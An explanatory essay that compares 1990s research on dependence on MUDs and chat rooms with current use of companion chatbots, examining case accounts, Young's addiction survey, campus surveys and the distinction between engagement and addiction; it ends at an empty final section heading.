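# What research on early online chat and MUD dependence suggests about companion chatbot risk

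## MUDs, chat rooms and companion chatbots

MUDs and chat rooms were the main places on the early internet where strangers talked live by typing. A MUD (short for Multi-User Dungeon) is a shared, text-based virtual world. A chat room is an online space for live typed conversation, usually without a virtual world. Both spread through universities in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and some users soon said they could not stop. Psychologists took up the complaint, gave it names such as "internet addiction", and argued for years over whether it was a disorder.

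Companion chatbots have revived questions about dependence on online chat. A companion chatbot is a generative AI system that people use for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. Some users find it hard to reduce their reliance on one, which is all "dependence" means here, without implying a diagnosis or harm. The older research studied an experience that seems similar to the user, typed conversation at any hour with an unseen partner, but nearly all of those partners were people. How far the old findings apply depends on how much of that experience remains when the partner is a chatbot.

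### An evening in a MUD

LambdaMOO is one of the best-documented MUDs. Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, started it on his own workstation in October 1990 and announced it to the public a few months later. MOO stands for "MUD, Object-Oriented", a type of MUD in which players can program new objects and behaviour from inside the world. The term "MUD" also covers other varieties, such as MUSH and MUCK.

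To get in, a player typed a short command that connected their computer to Curtis's over the internet. *LambdaMOO*, a history of the place by 50 Years of Text Games, reproduces the text that appeared next. The newcomer was in a dark coat closet, bumping into coats and sleeping people. A command to open the door led to a bright living room with a fireplace, bookcases and a cockatoo. The names of the other players in the room appeared below the description. One was "distracted" and another was "asleep", which meant that the player had logged off and left the character behind.

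Curtis's *Mudding* describes a handful of commands that players used to talk. "Say" sent a line to everyone in the same room, and "emote" described a gesture, so the others would read that a character named Munchkin smiles. "Whisper" reached one person in the room, and "page" reached one person elsewhere. "@who" listed everybody connected, with their location, how long they had been connected and how long since they last typed. The paper's sample list shows eleven players connected, six of them recently active. One had connected a minute earlier, and Curtis's own character had been connected for three days.

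Players also created their own characters, choosing a name and a gender (the options included neuter and plural) and writing a description for others to read. Many of these descriptions were wish fulfilment, and Curtis lost count of the "mysterious but unmistakably powerful" figures he saw. Most people soon tired of playing a part, however, and talked more or less as themselves. Players could also build rooms and objects that stayed in place between sessions for others to find, but Curtis observed that most players spent the majority of their active time in conversation.

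Conversation in MUDs was often slow because people had to type. While one player was typing, the other would think of something else and say that too, so even two players usually had several threads going. Sometimes no answer came, and a player couldn't tell whether the other person was ignoring them or had stepped away from the computer.

### An evening in a chat room

Internet Relay Chat, or IRC, was the main early network of chat rooms. Jarkko Oikarinen wrote the first version at the University of Oulu in Finland in 1988. According to *Internet Relay Chat Protocol* (Oikarinen and Reed, 1993), it began as a way for the users of one bulletin board to chat among themselves and grew into a worldwide network of linked servers.

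*Electropolis* (Reid, 1991), an honours thesis at the University of Melbourne, describes how people used IRC. Users saw no conversation when they started the program. They could list who was connected and which "channels", or rooms, those people were in, with names ranging from "Finland" to "hottub". Once they joined a channel, each line they typed went to everyone in it unless they addressed it to one person. Users could create a channel by typing a name that was not already in use, which put them in charge of it, with the power to limit entry or throw people out. Volunteers ran the servers.

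IRC had no house to explore and little to build. Regulars were known by their nicknames and their reputations for being quick, funny or kind. Howard Rheingold, in *Real-time Tribes*, describes the talk as a stream, with new lines appearing at the bottom of the screen and old ones scrolling off the top. Students and programmers would leave a small IRC window open all day and join in when something interested them. The system stored none of the talk, so anyone who was away missed it. This was less true of MUDs, where some trace of events usually remained.

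IRC and MUDs both included programs as well as people. IRC users ran small programs called bots that greeted newcomers. Turkle's *Constructions and Reconstructions of Self* mentions Julia, an early MUD chatbot that "pretends" to be a person. Julia was useful because it gave players directions and helped them find their friends.

### Who was there, and what it cost them

At first very few people could use MUDs or chat rooms from home. Curtis judged from network addresses that well over 90% of LambdaMOO's players belonged to colleges and universities, mostly as students. He guessed that over 70% were male and that, against expectation, no more than half worked in computing. Reid likewise thought most IRC users belonged to universities, often as computer science students. She put IRC's normal population in 1991 at two or three hundred people, though Rheingold was soon writing of thousands. Curtis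 counted almost 200 MUDs and estimated that they had 20,000 active players worldwide, a figure he thought too low.

The earliest stories of overuse come from an unusual group because these people, unlike the general public, could go online for free. They were young and educated, often lived on campus, and could stay online through the night with nobody waiting for the phone line. A student who spent thirty hours a week on a MUD lost work or sleep but did not pay for the time online.

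Home users came online largely through commercial services such as America Online (AOL), CompuServe and Prodigy, which they reached by modem over the telephone. Times Mirror Center's *Americans Going Online…Explosive Growth, Uncertain Destinations*, a national survey from June 1995, found that the number of subscribers to such services had risen from 5 million to nearly 12 million in little more than a year. According to Pew Research Center, 14% of American adults had internet access in 1995. The household figures in Newburger's (2001) *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* begin in 1997, when 18% of homes had someone online. That share rose to 26% in 1998 and 42% in 2000.

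Most of the newcomers were not heavy users. In the Times Mirror survey, only 20% of those online went online every day, and 32% would have missed it "a lot". But 28% had at some time stayed online for three hours or more, and 23% had an "online buddy" they had never met.

Many early chat users paid by the hour. CNNfn's *AOL pricing draws fire* (1996) reports that until late 1996 AOL charged $9.95 a month for five hours and $2.95 for each additional hour. At those rates, an hour of chat a day came to about $84 a month, and three hours a night to about $261. Hourly pricing discouraged long sessions, but it also meant that AOL earned more when users stayed online anyway. Wired's *Keyword* (1996), an article about AOL when it hosted 7,000 chat rooms a night, credits subscribers with triple-digit monthly bills for keeping the company profitable. Then rivals began selling unlimited access for a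 flat fee, and AOL introduced its own unlimited plan at $19.95 a month, so a long evening in a chat room no longer cost subscribers more than a short one.

### Companion chatbots

A session with a companion chatbot begins with a choice of character. On Character.AI, one of the large services, users can browse bots made by other users, including romantic partners, fictional characters, mentors and therapists. They can also create their own by giving it a name, a personality and some rules of behaviour, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*. A chatbot user can therefore design the other party in the conversation, while a MUD player wrote only his own description and had no such control over the other players.

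The replies come from a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. When the user sends a message, the company's software combines it with the character's description, the recent conversation and, in many products, saved notes about the user from earlier conversations. The model generates a reply to all of this, normally within seconds. It keeps nothing from one message to the next. The user feels remembered because the company stores text on its servers, and the company decides how much to store and for how long.

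People usually talk to a companion chatbot alone, with no regulars to point out that they have been online for hours and no channel operator to remove them. The company running the service commonly offers a free version and charges a flat monthly fee for more, and it has commercial reasons to want people to come back.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots this way depend a good deal on how the question is worded. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, and a third of them consider the bot a friend. Those are general-purpose assistants, so a definition of companion chatbots limited to products sold as companions would miss much of the use. The share may be higher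 among young people. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, described in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), 33% said they had an AI companion.

Zhang and colleagues' survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI shows that such counts depend on the question. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% described a friend, companion, romantic partner or something similar when asked to write about the relationship in their own words. The 237 participants who shared their chat histories provided 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions, or about a hundred messages a session. These were volunteers on a platform built for role-play, so the average is weak evidence about chatbot users in general, but it does show that long conversations are not unusual on that platform.

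| | MUD | Chat room | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Other players, and a few simple bots | Other users, and a few simple bots | A language model playing a character |
| When | Any hour, if someone is on and paying attention | Any hour, if someone is on and paying attention | Any hour, within seconds |
| Cost to the user | Usually nothing on campus; connection charges at home | Nothing on campus; hourly fees on AOL until late 1996, then a flat fee | Often free, or a flat monthly fee |
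| Memory | Rooms, objects and characters last; players remember each other | IRC stores nothing; regulars remember each other | Saved conversations and, in many products, notes about the user |
| Who else is present | Up to a few dozen players, plus volunteer administrators | The other people in the channel | Usually nobody |
| Who profits from longer sessions | Usually nobody; access providers that bill by the hour | Nobody on IRC; AOL while it billed by the hour | Potentially the company, if heavy users subscribe or stay longer |

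### When an old finding transfers

A finding about chat rooms transfers to companion chatbots if the mechanism that produced it is also present in chatbots and the finding does not depend on anything they lack, above all a human partner. The resemblances in the table are not enough by themselves to show that a finding transfers, since it might rest on a feature that chatbots lack.

The finding that MUDs kept players up late also applies to companion chatbots. Curtis published the average number of players on LambdaMOO for each hour of the day. It peaked at about 44 at 9 p.m. Pacific time and fell to between ten and eleven at 4 a.m. Some of those ten were no doubt in Europe, where it was lunchtime, and others were connected but idle. Still, a player in California who had meant to stop at midnight could generally find someone to talk to at one, two and three, and Curtis connected the overuse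 he saw with "24-hour access". Chatbots are also available at all hours. The effect doesn't seem to require a human on the other end, because people stay up when they keep getting replies worth answering, and a chatbot replies sooner.

The evidence on lost sleep from MUDs and chat rooms applies only partly to chatbots, though. Some late nights must have come from other people's timetables. An Australian with friends in Boston had to be awake when they were, and anyone who left a good conversation on IRC missed the rest of it. Chatbot users do not have this reason to stay up, because they can resume a conversation at any time. But human partners also got tired and logged off, which probably sent a fair number of people to bed. Chatbots do not get tired, so their users lose that prompt to stop. The first difference should reduce lost sleep and the second should increase it, but the old evidence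 cannot show which effect is stronger. It is good reason to look for lost sleep among chatbot users, but only studies of those users can measure how much there is.

Early online chat also led to some happy offline relationships. Rheingold reproduces the engagement notice of a couple who had met on IRC about four months earlier, when she was looking through a list of names for someone to chat with and thought his seemed "cute, non-scary". Curtis knew of similar couples on MUDs. These relationships could start because it is easy to talk to a stranger when little is at stake, and it is just as easy to start talking to a chatbot, perhaps easier. But the couple could get engaged only because each was talking to a real person, and they could meet in Pittsburgh for a weekend. These reports are therefore no reason to expect that talking to a chatbot will grow into an offline relationship.

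## How players and observers described overuse

Between 1990 and 1996, most of the evidence of overuse came from stories players told about themselves. A handful of observers, several of whom also played, wrote these stories down. Surveys came later, starting with one by the psychologist Kimberly Young.

### The missed train

Curtis, who ran LambdaMOO, wrote that some players spent as much as 35 hours out of 48 connected and talking. He knew many who had taken fairly drastic steps to cut back because they felt the habit had got out of control.

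One college student told him that he had missed his train home for Christmas by five hours because he could not stop talking to people on a MUD. The student phoned his parents and lied about the reason. He took a later train and arrived at 12:30 a.m., but instead of going to his parents' house, he found an open terminal room at the local university and connected for another two and a half hours. Meanwhile, his parents had called the police.

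Curtis thought these players were addicted "to communication" and that the computer was more or less irrelevant. MUDs, he argued, offered a great variety of people to talk to at any hour. In *Mad User Disease*, a 1996 magazine article, he put the number of people on LambdaMOO at more than 100 "even at four in the morning", about ten times his 1992 figure for that hour.

The student's story fits this explanation, since it was the talk he could not leave. But Curtis heard the story from the student himself and could not check it. He also warned readers that he had no training in sociology, anthropology or psychology. The MUD he observed offered little to do except talk and build, so he was likely to meet people who had stayed for the talk.

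### Twenty, forty and eighty hours a week

The most detailed early account is *Identity Workshop*, which Bruckman finished in April 1992 as a graduate student at MIT's Media Laboratory. It draws on interviews, posts to a players' newsgroup (a public discussion board), a small survey and her own time playing on TrekMUSE, a MUD based on *Star Trek*.

Amherst College in Massachusetts had banned MUDs a few months earlier, as many colleges did. According to Bruckman, administrators mostly worried about the load on scarce computers, though they often also feared that some students were becoming addicted. An Amherst player she calls Felix had posted an upset message about the ban and then had to defend himself. He admitted that he had been "freaked" by the loss but denied that he now lay under the covers, afraid to face the world. He wrote that he had spent only about 20 hours a week on MUDs and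 that some of his friends had spent four times as much. To Bruckman he sounded defensive, as though he were also trying to convince himself.

Playing twenty hours a week was ordinary among committed players. In March 1992 Bruckman posted seven questions to the newsgroup and received 57 replies. Respondents played an average of 20.2 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 16.9, so some played far more than others. Eighteen respondents (32%) had cut their hours markedly because of other demands in their lives.

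Bruckman acknowledged that her sample was not representative. Two-thirds of the respondents were wizards, players with special powers over a MUD, although wizards made up only a small percentage of players. Their overrepresentation matters fairly little, because they averaged 21.4 hours and everyone else averaged 17.7. The larger problem is that people who read a newsgroup about MUDs and answered a stranger's questions were probably keen players already. The sample largely misses casual players, which pushes the average up. It also largely misses people who had quit completely, some of whom may have quit because they were in trouble. None of the seven questions asked whether people found it hard to stop, so the replies cannot be used to estimate a rate of addiction.

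The kinds of MUD that respondents played complicate Curtis's explanation. Twenty-five played mainly adventure MUDs, where players killed monsters for points and typically needed hundreds of hours to become a wizard. Twenty-six played mainly social MUDs, and six played both. Someone who stayed up all night on an adventure MUD could have been trying to reach the next rank as much as enjoying the conversation. Overuse driven by rank would be a poor guide to companion chatbots, which usually have no ranks.

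### Regret and disapproval

Bruckman's test for addiction was whether a player had come to feel that the time was wasted, regretted that MUDs were crowding out other activities, and still had difficulty stopping. If a player was happy with how he spent his time, she thought it "tempting but dangerous" for anyone else to call it a problem.

Her heaviest player shows why she drew the line there. DePlane, a college freshman, told her he spent twelve hours a day on MUDs, and she believed him because he was there, and talking, every time she logged on. The night they met, he announced that he had been connected for 26 hours and asked the crowd to dare him to reach 48. Yet he held a part-time job and reported getting at least Bs in all his classes. He managed this partly by sleeping only four hours a night, which left about eight hours a day for everything else.

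DePlane also said that he used to drink heavily and had been "somewhat suicidal", and that MUDs had given him something safer and more fun to do. When a fire in his dormitory destroyed almost everything he owned, he turned to MUDs even more, and his friends there helped him through it. He had met a girlfriend on a MUD and flown across the country to see her. He thought he would probably give up one of his two MUDs if she moved nearby.

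DePlane expressed no regret, so by Bruckman's test he was not addicted. That seems fair, although the only evidence that he had stopped drinking is his own word. The test was also incomplete, since DePlane had not tried to cut down and neither he nor Bruckman knew how hard that would have been.

Foo, aged 22, played about half as much and had more to lose. He was logged on all day at his job, playing whenever his boss was not looking, and he kept putting off the last requirements for his computer science degree. Bruckman judged that he was "courting danger", but Foo's own misgivings were mostly about the other players. At a weekend party for players, he watched a man in a Klingon costume sing and dance along to children's educational videos, and feared he would end up the same way. He felt better after a second, more normal party. Bruckman describes no attempt by Foo to stop and no sign that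 he minded the hours, so he does not meet her test either, even though he, unlike the other player, was neglecting his responsibilities.

That is a serious weakness, because people can damage their jobs without regretting it, at least until they lose them. A measure based on regret will miss these people, while one based on hours would have identified DePlane first.

Regret can also depend partly on other people's disapproval, as Bruckman's own experience suggests. She told a fellow player, Tao, that she always felt guilty after a long session, "like I'm a loser", and couldn't explain why. That same week she had gone out dancing with friends until two in the morning and felt good about herself afterwards. Both evenings took up her time, but she seemed to see herself as a different kind of person after each, and other people had probably influenced that view. Tao's regret was more substantial.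 Reading her draft had made him notice how often he used MUDs as a substitute for the rest of his life, and he told her that he was lonely and needed companionship offline.

The Village Voice's *It’s a Mud, Mud, Mud, Mud World* (1994), a journalist's account of the summer he spent on LambdaMOO, matches the test more clearly. For six weeks he stayed online until his eyes hurt, lived on toast and chips, and washed less and less. His freelance work almost stopped. Getting out took "sheer necessity" and an unusual effort of will. He attributed the attraction to his work, because writers work alone and rarely see how readers respond, whereas on a MUD living people answered at once.

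Chatbots also answer quickly, but no living person is replying. His isolation came partly from his modem tying up the telephone line, a problem with no counterpart today. Friends who called kept getting a busy signal and eventually gave up.

### Control, mastery and a second look at DePlane

Sherry Turkle, the MIT professor who taught Bruckman and later hired her, had an older explanation for people who could not leave their computers. In *The Second Self* (1984), which Bruckman quotes at length, Turkle argued that children gain confidence by mastering a small, safe world such as chess, sport or programming. In adolescence that world becomes a refuge from sex and from the demands of other people. Most teenagers leave it at their own pace, but a few find the world outside so threatening that they stay, and define themselves by what they can control. In her account, they are addicted to "playing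 with the issue of control" rather than to programming itself.

Bruckman saw the difficulty in applying Turkle's account of programmers to MUDs. The programmer Turkle described preferred things to people, and MUDs were full of people. A player could control his name, his description and how much he revealed, but not how others replied. Chatbots are arguably closer to programming, since users can design the character and start again if they dislike it. If mastery was part of what kept programmers at their computers, it deserves more attention with chatbots than it got with MUDs.

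In *Constructions and Reconstructions of Self in Virtual Reality*, Turkle compared MUDs with psychotherapy. She observed that friends and relatives seriously accuse someone of being addicted to therapy only when they suspect that the patient is going over the same conflicts repeatedly without resolving them. She thought the same standard should apply to MUDs. One player, a physics graduate student with a weak heart and only one friend, was logged on for at least 40 hours a week. He told her, "I do it so I can talk to people," and she credited MUDs with the only romance he had ever had.

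Her main example of recovery is a freshman she calls Robert, who played more than 80 hours a week for several months, and more than 120 around the time of a dormitory fire. By the end of the school year he had a flat, a sales job and a rock band, and had almost stopped playing MUDs. He thought they had served their purpose by keeping him too busy for suicidal thoughts.

Turkle's Robert and Bruckman's DePlane are very probably the same student. Both were freshmen with alcoholic fathers who lost their belongings in a dormitory fire and slept four hours a night, and both described MUDs in nearly the same words as a safer and more enjoyable alternative to drinking. Turkle also credits Bruckman as her research assistant on the project. Neither writer says the two are the same person, but treating them as separate cases probably counts one student twice. Together, the accounts give a fuller and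 less reassuring picture of him. With 120 hours of play and 28 of sleep a week, he had under three hours a day for food, classes and work.

Turkle's standard is also hard to apply while someone is still playing heavily. She could say that Robert had been working through his troubles because she knew how things turned out for him. A parent or college counsellor that winter would have seen a student who hardly slept and had almost stopped doing anything else.

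### Chat rooms and the alarm on campus

Researchers studied IRC less. Reid approached it as a cultural historian and called it "essentially a playground", where people could experiment freely with how they presented themselves. Rheingold, building on her thesis, thought the idea of mastery applied there too. Undergraduates who could reply quickly and well could gain a status on a channel that they could not gain elsewhere, and its regulars might be the first in-group that had ever accepted them.

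Rheingold also read alt.irc.recovery, a newsgroup where current and former IRC addicts compared notes. Many confessed that constant chat had led them to see less of friends who lived nearby, which in the long run left them lonelier than before whenever they were not connected. Enough people believed IRC was bad for them to keep a support group going, and Rheingold thought this suggested there might be a real problem. But without systematic case histories, he considered any conclusion about IRC's dangers premature. He also asked what authority anyone had to intervene if a lonely person chose to spend hours a day joking with strangers.

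Kelly and Rheingold (1993) gave a more dramatic account in *The Dragon Ate My Homework*, a report for *Wired*. They opened with David, a student who spent twelve hours a day as a swashbuckling explorer when he should have been in class. They also wrote, without giving a source, that players "commonly" spent four or five hours a day on MUDs. That comes to 28 to 35 hours a week, well above the average among Bruckman's self-selected enthusiasts.

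The article reported that educators were alarmed and that Australia had banned MUDs altogether, but it attributed the bans mainly to limited capacity. Nonstop play could cripple a college computer centre, and MUDs were crowding out other traffic on Australia's few data lines to the rest of the world. The bans are therefore good evidence of heavy use by students but weak evidence of harm, because a college short of computing power would have had reason to ban any game that popular, even a harmless one.

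Many readers wrote to *Wired* afterwards. According to The Village Voice, they described ruined academic careers, broken relationships and students who had to be removed from their workstations by force. People with a disaster to report are the most likely to write in, but these readers had no obvious connection to one another. Their stories also resemble those of Curtis's student, who missed a train because he could not leave a conversation, and the IRC users, who saw less of their friends nearby. These accounts are enough to establish that some people stayed connected at the expense of the rest of their lives.

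These accounts are not enough to establish how common overuse was. In *Hooked On-Line* (The Christian Science Monitor, July 1994), an administrator at the University of North Carolina said that the overwhelming majority of students were not addicted. He may well have been right, but neither he nor the people who were alarmed had counted.

The accounts also differ on cause. DePlane went online more because of troubles he already had, while the posters on alt.irc.recovery said the chat came before their loneliness. In the same newspaper article, Bruckman argued that the troubles come first. She said that heroin is addictive because of the drug itself, but that when deeply troubled people overuse an online service, "it's a reflection of them rather than the technology". By then she had followed three heavy users for more than a year each. One, a young woman who was online day and night, told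 Bruckman that she would have killed herself without the support she found there. The woman eventually worked through her problems.

That is a good reason not to treat long hours as harmful in themselves. But three people provide very little evidence about cause, and Bruckman had no comparison group of equally troubled people who stayed offline. Even if troubled people are the ones who overuse the technology, its design could still matter, since some services may be much harder for them to leave than others.

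Chatbot users now post confessions on Reddit. Like the posts on alt.irc.recovery, these come from people who already think they have a problem, so they are no better a guide to how many users have one. But in the early stories, other people often witnessed the overuse. Bruckman and everyone else on the MUD could see that DePlane was always connected. Someone who talks to a chatbot until four in the morning usually does so unseen, and the only record besides the user's own account is on the company's servers. If the user agrees to share that record, as some Character.AI users did with Zhang and colleagues, researchers can check the story against the messages, which Curtis could not do with the student who missed his train.

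## The first surveys and the scales they left behind

The campus stories showed that some people struggled to stop, but nobody had asked a large number of them the same questions until Kimberly Young, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh at Bradford, did so in 1996. She presented *Internet Addiction* at a conference that August and published it in 1998. Researchers who study chatbot users still ask versions of her questions.

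### Eight questions from gambling

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual had no entry for internet addiction. Young thought the closest diagnosis was pathological gambling, because it involves a loss of control without an intoxicating substance. She dropped two of its ten criteria that she thought did not apply to the internet and turned the other eight into yes-or-no questions.

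She asked people whether they were preoccupied with the internet, needed more and more time on it to be satisfied, had repeatedly failed to cut back, became restless or irritable when they tried to, and stayed online longer than they had intended. She also asked whether they had put a relationship, job or education at risk, had lied to hide how involved they were, and went online to escape problems or relieve a low mood. She classed anyone who answered yes to five or more of the eight questions as "Dependent".

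A gambling diagnosis also required five symptoms, but from a list of ten, so Young considered her rule slightly stricter. She had no independent diagnosis to check it against and acknowledged that the questions needed further testing.

One of Young's changes made it easier to answer yes to the questions without having been harmed. A pathological gambler needs to bet increasing amounts of money, which is itself damaging for most people. Young replaced money with time, and somebody who wants more time in a chat room may be neglecting his children or may just have found something he likes.

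### Who answered

Young recruited volunteers through newspaper advertisements, flyers on college campuses and online support groups for internet addiction. Others found her survey by searching the web for "Internet addiction". The psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg had started one of the support groups partly as a joke, but the people who responded were serious, according to *Net Addiction*, a *New York Times* report (Belluck, 1996).

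Young collected 605 surveys in three months. She reported 596 valid responses but classified only 496 people, 396 as Dependents and 100 as Non-Dependents. The 596 is probably a misprint, since her counts of men and women in the two groups add up to 396 and 100, and Belluck also gave the total as 496. Otherwise, 100 people are missing from the results.

Dependents estimated that they spent an average of 38.5 hours a week online for pleasure, compared with 4.9 for Non-Dependents. The questions clearly separated heavy users from light ones. But the standard deviations were about 8 and 5 hours, so few people can have been in the middle, at 15 or 20 hours a week, where it is hardest to tell a problem from a hobby.

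The two groups also differed in sex and age. About 60% of Dependents were women, whose average age was 43, while 64% of Non-Dependents were men, whose average age was 25. Young admitted that the groups were poorly matched, and some of the differences between them may have come from age or free time.

Young's most useful finding for chatbots is that Dependents and Non-Dependents favored different applications. Chat rooms were the most-used application for 35% of Dependents and 7% of Non-Dependents, and MUDs for 28% and 5%. Non-Dependents mostly preferred e-mail, the Web and tools for finding files. Young concluded that the internet itself was not addictive and that more interactive applications carried more risk. Recruiting in online support groups probably brought in people who liked talking to strangers online, which would exaggerate the difference. But the difference is large and fits what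 Curtis had seen on LambdaMOO.

Young also reported that 83% of Dependents had been online for less than a year, while 71% of Non-Dependents had been online for longer. She took this as a sign that addiction develops quickly, but it could also mean that heavy use is often a beginner's phase. People who had passed through that phase would have counted as Non-Dependents, if they answered the survey at all.

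More surprisingly, 54% of Dependents had no desire to cut down. Most of them would presumably not have counted as addicted under Bruckman's test, which required regret as well as difficulty stopping, although several told Young that they felt "completely hooked". The other 46% had tried repeatedly to cut down and failed. Some of these, the most convincing cases in the study, had cancelled their internet service, thrown out their modems or taken their computers apart, then bought or rebuilt what they needed to get back online.

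The figures for harm are harder to interpret. Among Dependents, 58% rated their academic problems as severe, and 51% said the same of problems at work. Young's table shows no Dependents without academic problems and none without problems at work. Yet 42% of Dependents were students, homemakers, retired or disabled, and had no job. Each percentage probably covers only the people to whom the question applied, but Young did not report how many there were.

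### A newcomer who scores five

Young's rule can classify people as addicted even if their use has done them no harm. Imagine a student who discovered chat rooms two months ago. She thinks about last night's conversation during lectures. She spends more time online each week as she makes friends there, and she usually stays on longer than she meant to. Before her exams she cuts back successfully, but it makes her irritable. After a bad day she logs in to forget her problems. Her grades are good, she still sees her other friends, and she has not lied to anyone about the chat rooms.

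| Young's question | The student in a chat room | The same student with a companion chatbot | Beard and Wolf's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupied | Yes | Yes | Required |
| Needs more time | Yes | Yes | Required |
| Has repeatedly failed to cut back | No | No | Required |
| Irritable when cutting back | Yes | Yes | Required |
| Stays on longer than intended | Yes | Yes | Required |
| Has put a relationship, job or education at risk | No | No | At least one of these three |
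| Has lied about involvement | No | No | At least one of these three |
| Uses it to escape problems or low mood | Yes | Yes | At least one of these three |

The student scores five, so Young would have called her Dependent. Beard and Wolf proposed a stricter rule in *Modification in the proposed diagnostic criteria for Internet addiction* (2001). A person must have every symptom marked "required" in the table and at least one of the others. The student does not qualify, because she cut back successfully when she tried.

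But suppose she had repeatedly tried and failed to keep to an hour a night. She would then have every required symptom, and logging in after a bad day would be the additional one. She would count as an addict under the stricter rule too, even though she still had good grades and plenty of friends.

The revision also excludes some people who are in serious trouble. A man might spend six hours a night in the same chat room for three years, lose his job over it, lie to his wife about it and be unable to stop. Young would have counted him as Dependent, but under Beard and Wolf's rule he is not addicted if he no longer needs increasing amounts of time.

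If the student talks to a companion chatbot instead, and "chatbot" replaces "Internet" in every question, her score stays the same under both rules, but some of her answers mean something different. Emotional support is one of the main reasons people use companion chatbots, so many users will say they use one to relieve a low mood simply because it is doing what they wanted it to do. Those users then need only four other symptoms to meet Young's threshold.

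Lying is also a less reliable sign of dependence with companion chatbots. Young's Dependents lied about how long they spent online or hid the bills. Someone with a chatbot boyfriend may hide the relationship because she expects people to laugh at her, even if she talks to it for only ten minutes a day.

Irritability, on the other hand, could be better evidence of dependence in a chatbot user than in a chat room user. A student who stays away from a chat room may be irritable because she is missing her friends and their conversation. No conversation goes on without her when she stays away from a chatbot, so her irritability is more likely to come from the interrupted habit.

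### Why 80% is not a rate

Young classified 80% of 496 people as Dependent. This figure does not measure how common dependence was, because people who thought they had a problem were much more likely to answer. They were the ones reading the support groups and searching for the phrase "Internet addiction".

Young's sample had 3.96 Dependents for every Non-Dependent. If 5% of all internet users were dependent, there would be 19 other users for each dependent one, and Dependents would have to be about 75 times as likely as others to respond (3.96 × 19) to produce her sample. If only 2% were dependent, they would have to be about 194 times as likely. Neither figure seems absurd, because Young recruited partly in support groups for addicts. She did not measure how much more likely Dependents were to respond, so her result is compatible with almost any rate of dependence in the population.

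Young warned that her volunteers might have had unusually bad experiences and that the harm might be "greatly overstated". She told Belluck that between 2% and 5% of the 20 million Americans online might be addicted, an estimate she based on an analogy with alcoholism. That would be 400,000 to a million people, but few were asking for help. Belluck reported that a computer addiction clinic at McLean Hospital near Boston had about two visits a week, mostly from worried relatives and friends. Jonathan Kandell, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, had spent a year trying to find enough students for a support group. He thought many addicts were in denial, but his difficulty could also mean that few students were addicted.

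### The campus surveys

Surveys of students produced much lower rates. *Internet Use, Abuse, and Dependence Among Students at a Southeastern Regional University*, a later campus survey, cites three of them. Scherer surveyed students at the University of Texas at Austin, Morahan-Martin and Schumacher surveyed undergraduates at Bryant College in Rhode Island, and Anderson surveyed students at several colleges.

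| Survey | People | Cut-off | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young (1998) | 496 volunteers, some from addiction support groups | 5 of 8 symptoms, from gambling | 80% |
| Scherer (1997) | 531 students; the rate is for those online at least weekly | 3 of 10 symptoms, from substance dependence | 13% |
| Morahan-Martin and Schumacher (2000) | 277 students who used the internet | 4 of 13 symptoms | 8.1% |
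| Anderson (2001) | About 1,300 students | 3 of 7 symptoms, from substance dependence | About 9% |

These rates are better evidence than Young's 80%, because the researchers did not specifically recruit people who already called themselves addicts. The rates are also fairly close together, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each team used its own symptom list and cut-off, and requiring one symptom more or fewer could have changed the result considerably.

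The surveys also probably didn't find the same condition that Young did. Scherer's dependent students were online for about 11 hours a week, and the other students for about 8. The average player in Bruckman's survey spent 20 hours a week on MUDs alone, and Young's Dependents spent 38.5 hours a week online. Some of Scherer's students may well have had a real problem, but it is unlikely to have been the same one that kept DePlane up all night.

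These findings don't show how common dependence was among the general public. Students had free access, so they probably overused the internet more than most adults did. The Southeastern survey at least included harm in its definition of "abuse". Students had to report a pattern of use that caused significant impairment or distress, such as failing to meet major responsibilities, so a happy newcomer without such problems would not qualify.

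### Separating enthusiasm from addiction

Her case illustrates a confusion that the psychologist John Charlton had begun to study in the late 1990s. The University of Bolton's *Refining criteria for computer-related addictions* explains that he suspected that researchers who borrowed gambling criteria were mistaking keen computer users for addicted ones. His first study, of computing in general, supported this suspicion.

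In *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing*, Charlton and Danforth (2007) then tested it on *Asheron's Call*, a game much like an adventure MUD with graphics, in which thousands of players shared a fantasy world. They surveyed 442 people over the internet and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds sets of questions people tend to answer in similar ways. If all the supposed symptoms of addiction reflected one underlying problem, the questions about them should have formed a single set.

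The criteria formed two groups. The first consisted of conflict with other people or activities, withdrawal symptoms, relapse after trying to stop, and "behavioural salience", meaning that the game dominates what a person does. Charlton and Danforth called these the core criteria and took them as signs of addiction. The second consisted of thinking about the game a great deal, needing more time on it, and getting a buzz from it. They called these the peripheral criteria and took them as signs of high engagement, which is not a disorder.

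By this standard, the newcomer in the chat room meets only one core criterion, irritability, and only mildly. Her preoccupation and growing hours are peripheral criteria. She has had no conflict or relapse, and chat does not dominate her life. Charlton and Danforth's strictest classification required all of the core criteria, so she falls well short of it. Players who met all of them spent significantly more time on the game than players who met only peripheral criteria.

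It is less clear whether the student is safe from addiction. More players met the peripheral criteria than the core ones, and Charlton and Danforth inferred that the peripheral criteria appear first as addiction develops, so she could be at an early stage. But they questioned players only once, and their results would look much the same if most enthusiasts never became addicted. Only a longitudinal study, which measures the same people at two or more times, could show how many do become addicted.

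Later research supported the distinction. *Validating the distinction between computer addiction and engagement* (Charlton and Danforth, 2010) reports that, among 388 players, those with higher addiction scores tended to be less extraverted, agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, while engagement had little relation to personality. Both samples were people who chose to answer questions about a game they played. Brunborg, Hanss and colleagues (2015), in *Core and Peripheral Criteria of Video Game Addiction*, surveyed 10,081 Norwegians aged 16 to 74 and also found that the core and peripheral criteria were best treated separately. This is a strong reason not to combine the two kinds into one score, though it doesn't settle whether the core criteria amount to a psychiatric disorder.

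### The same questions for chatbot users

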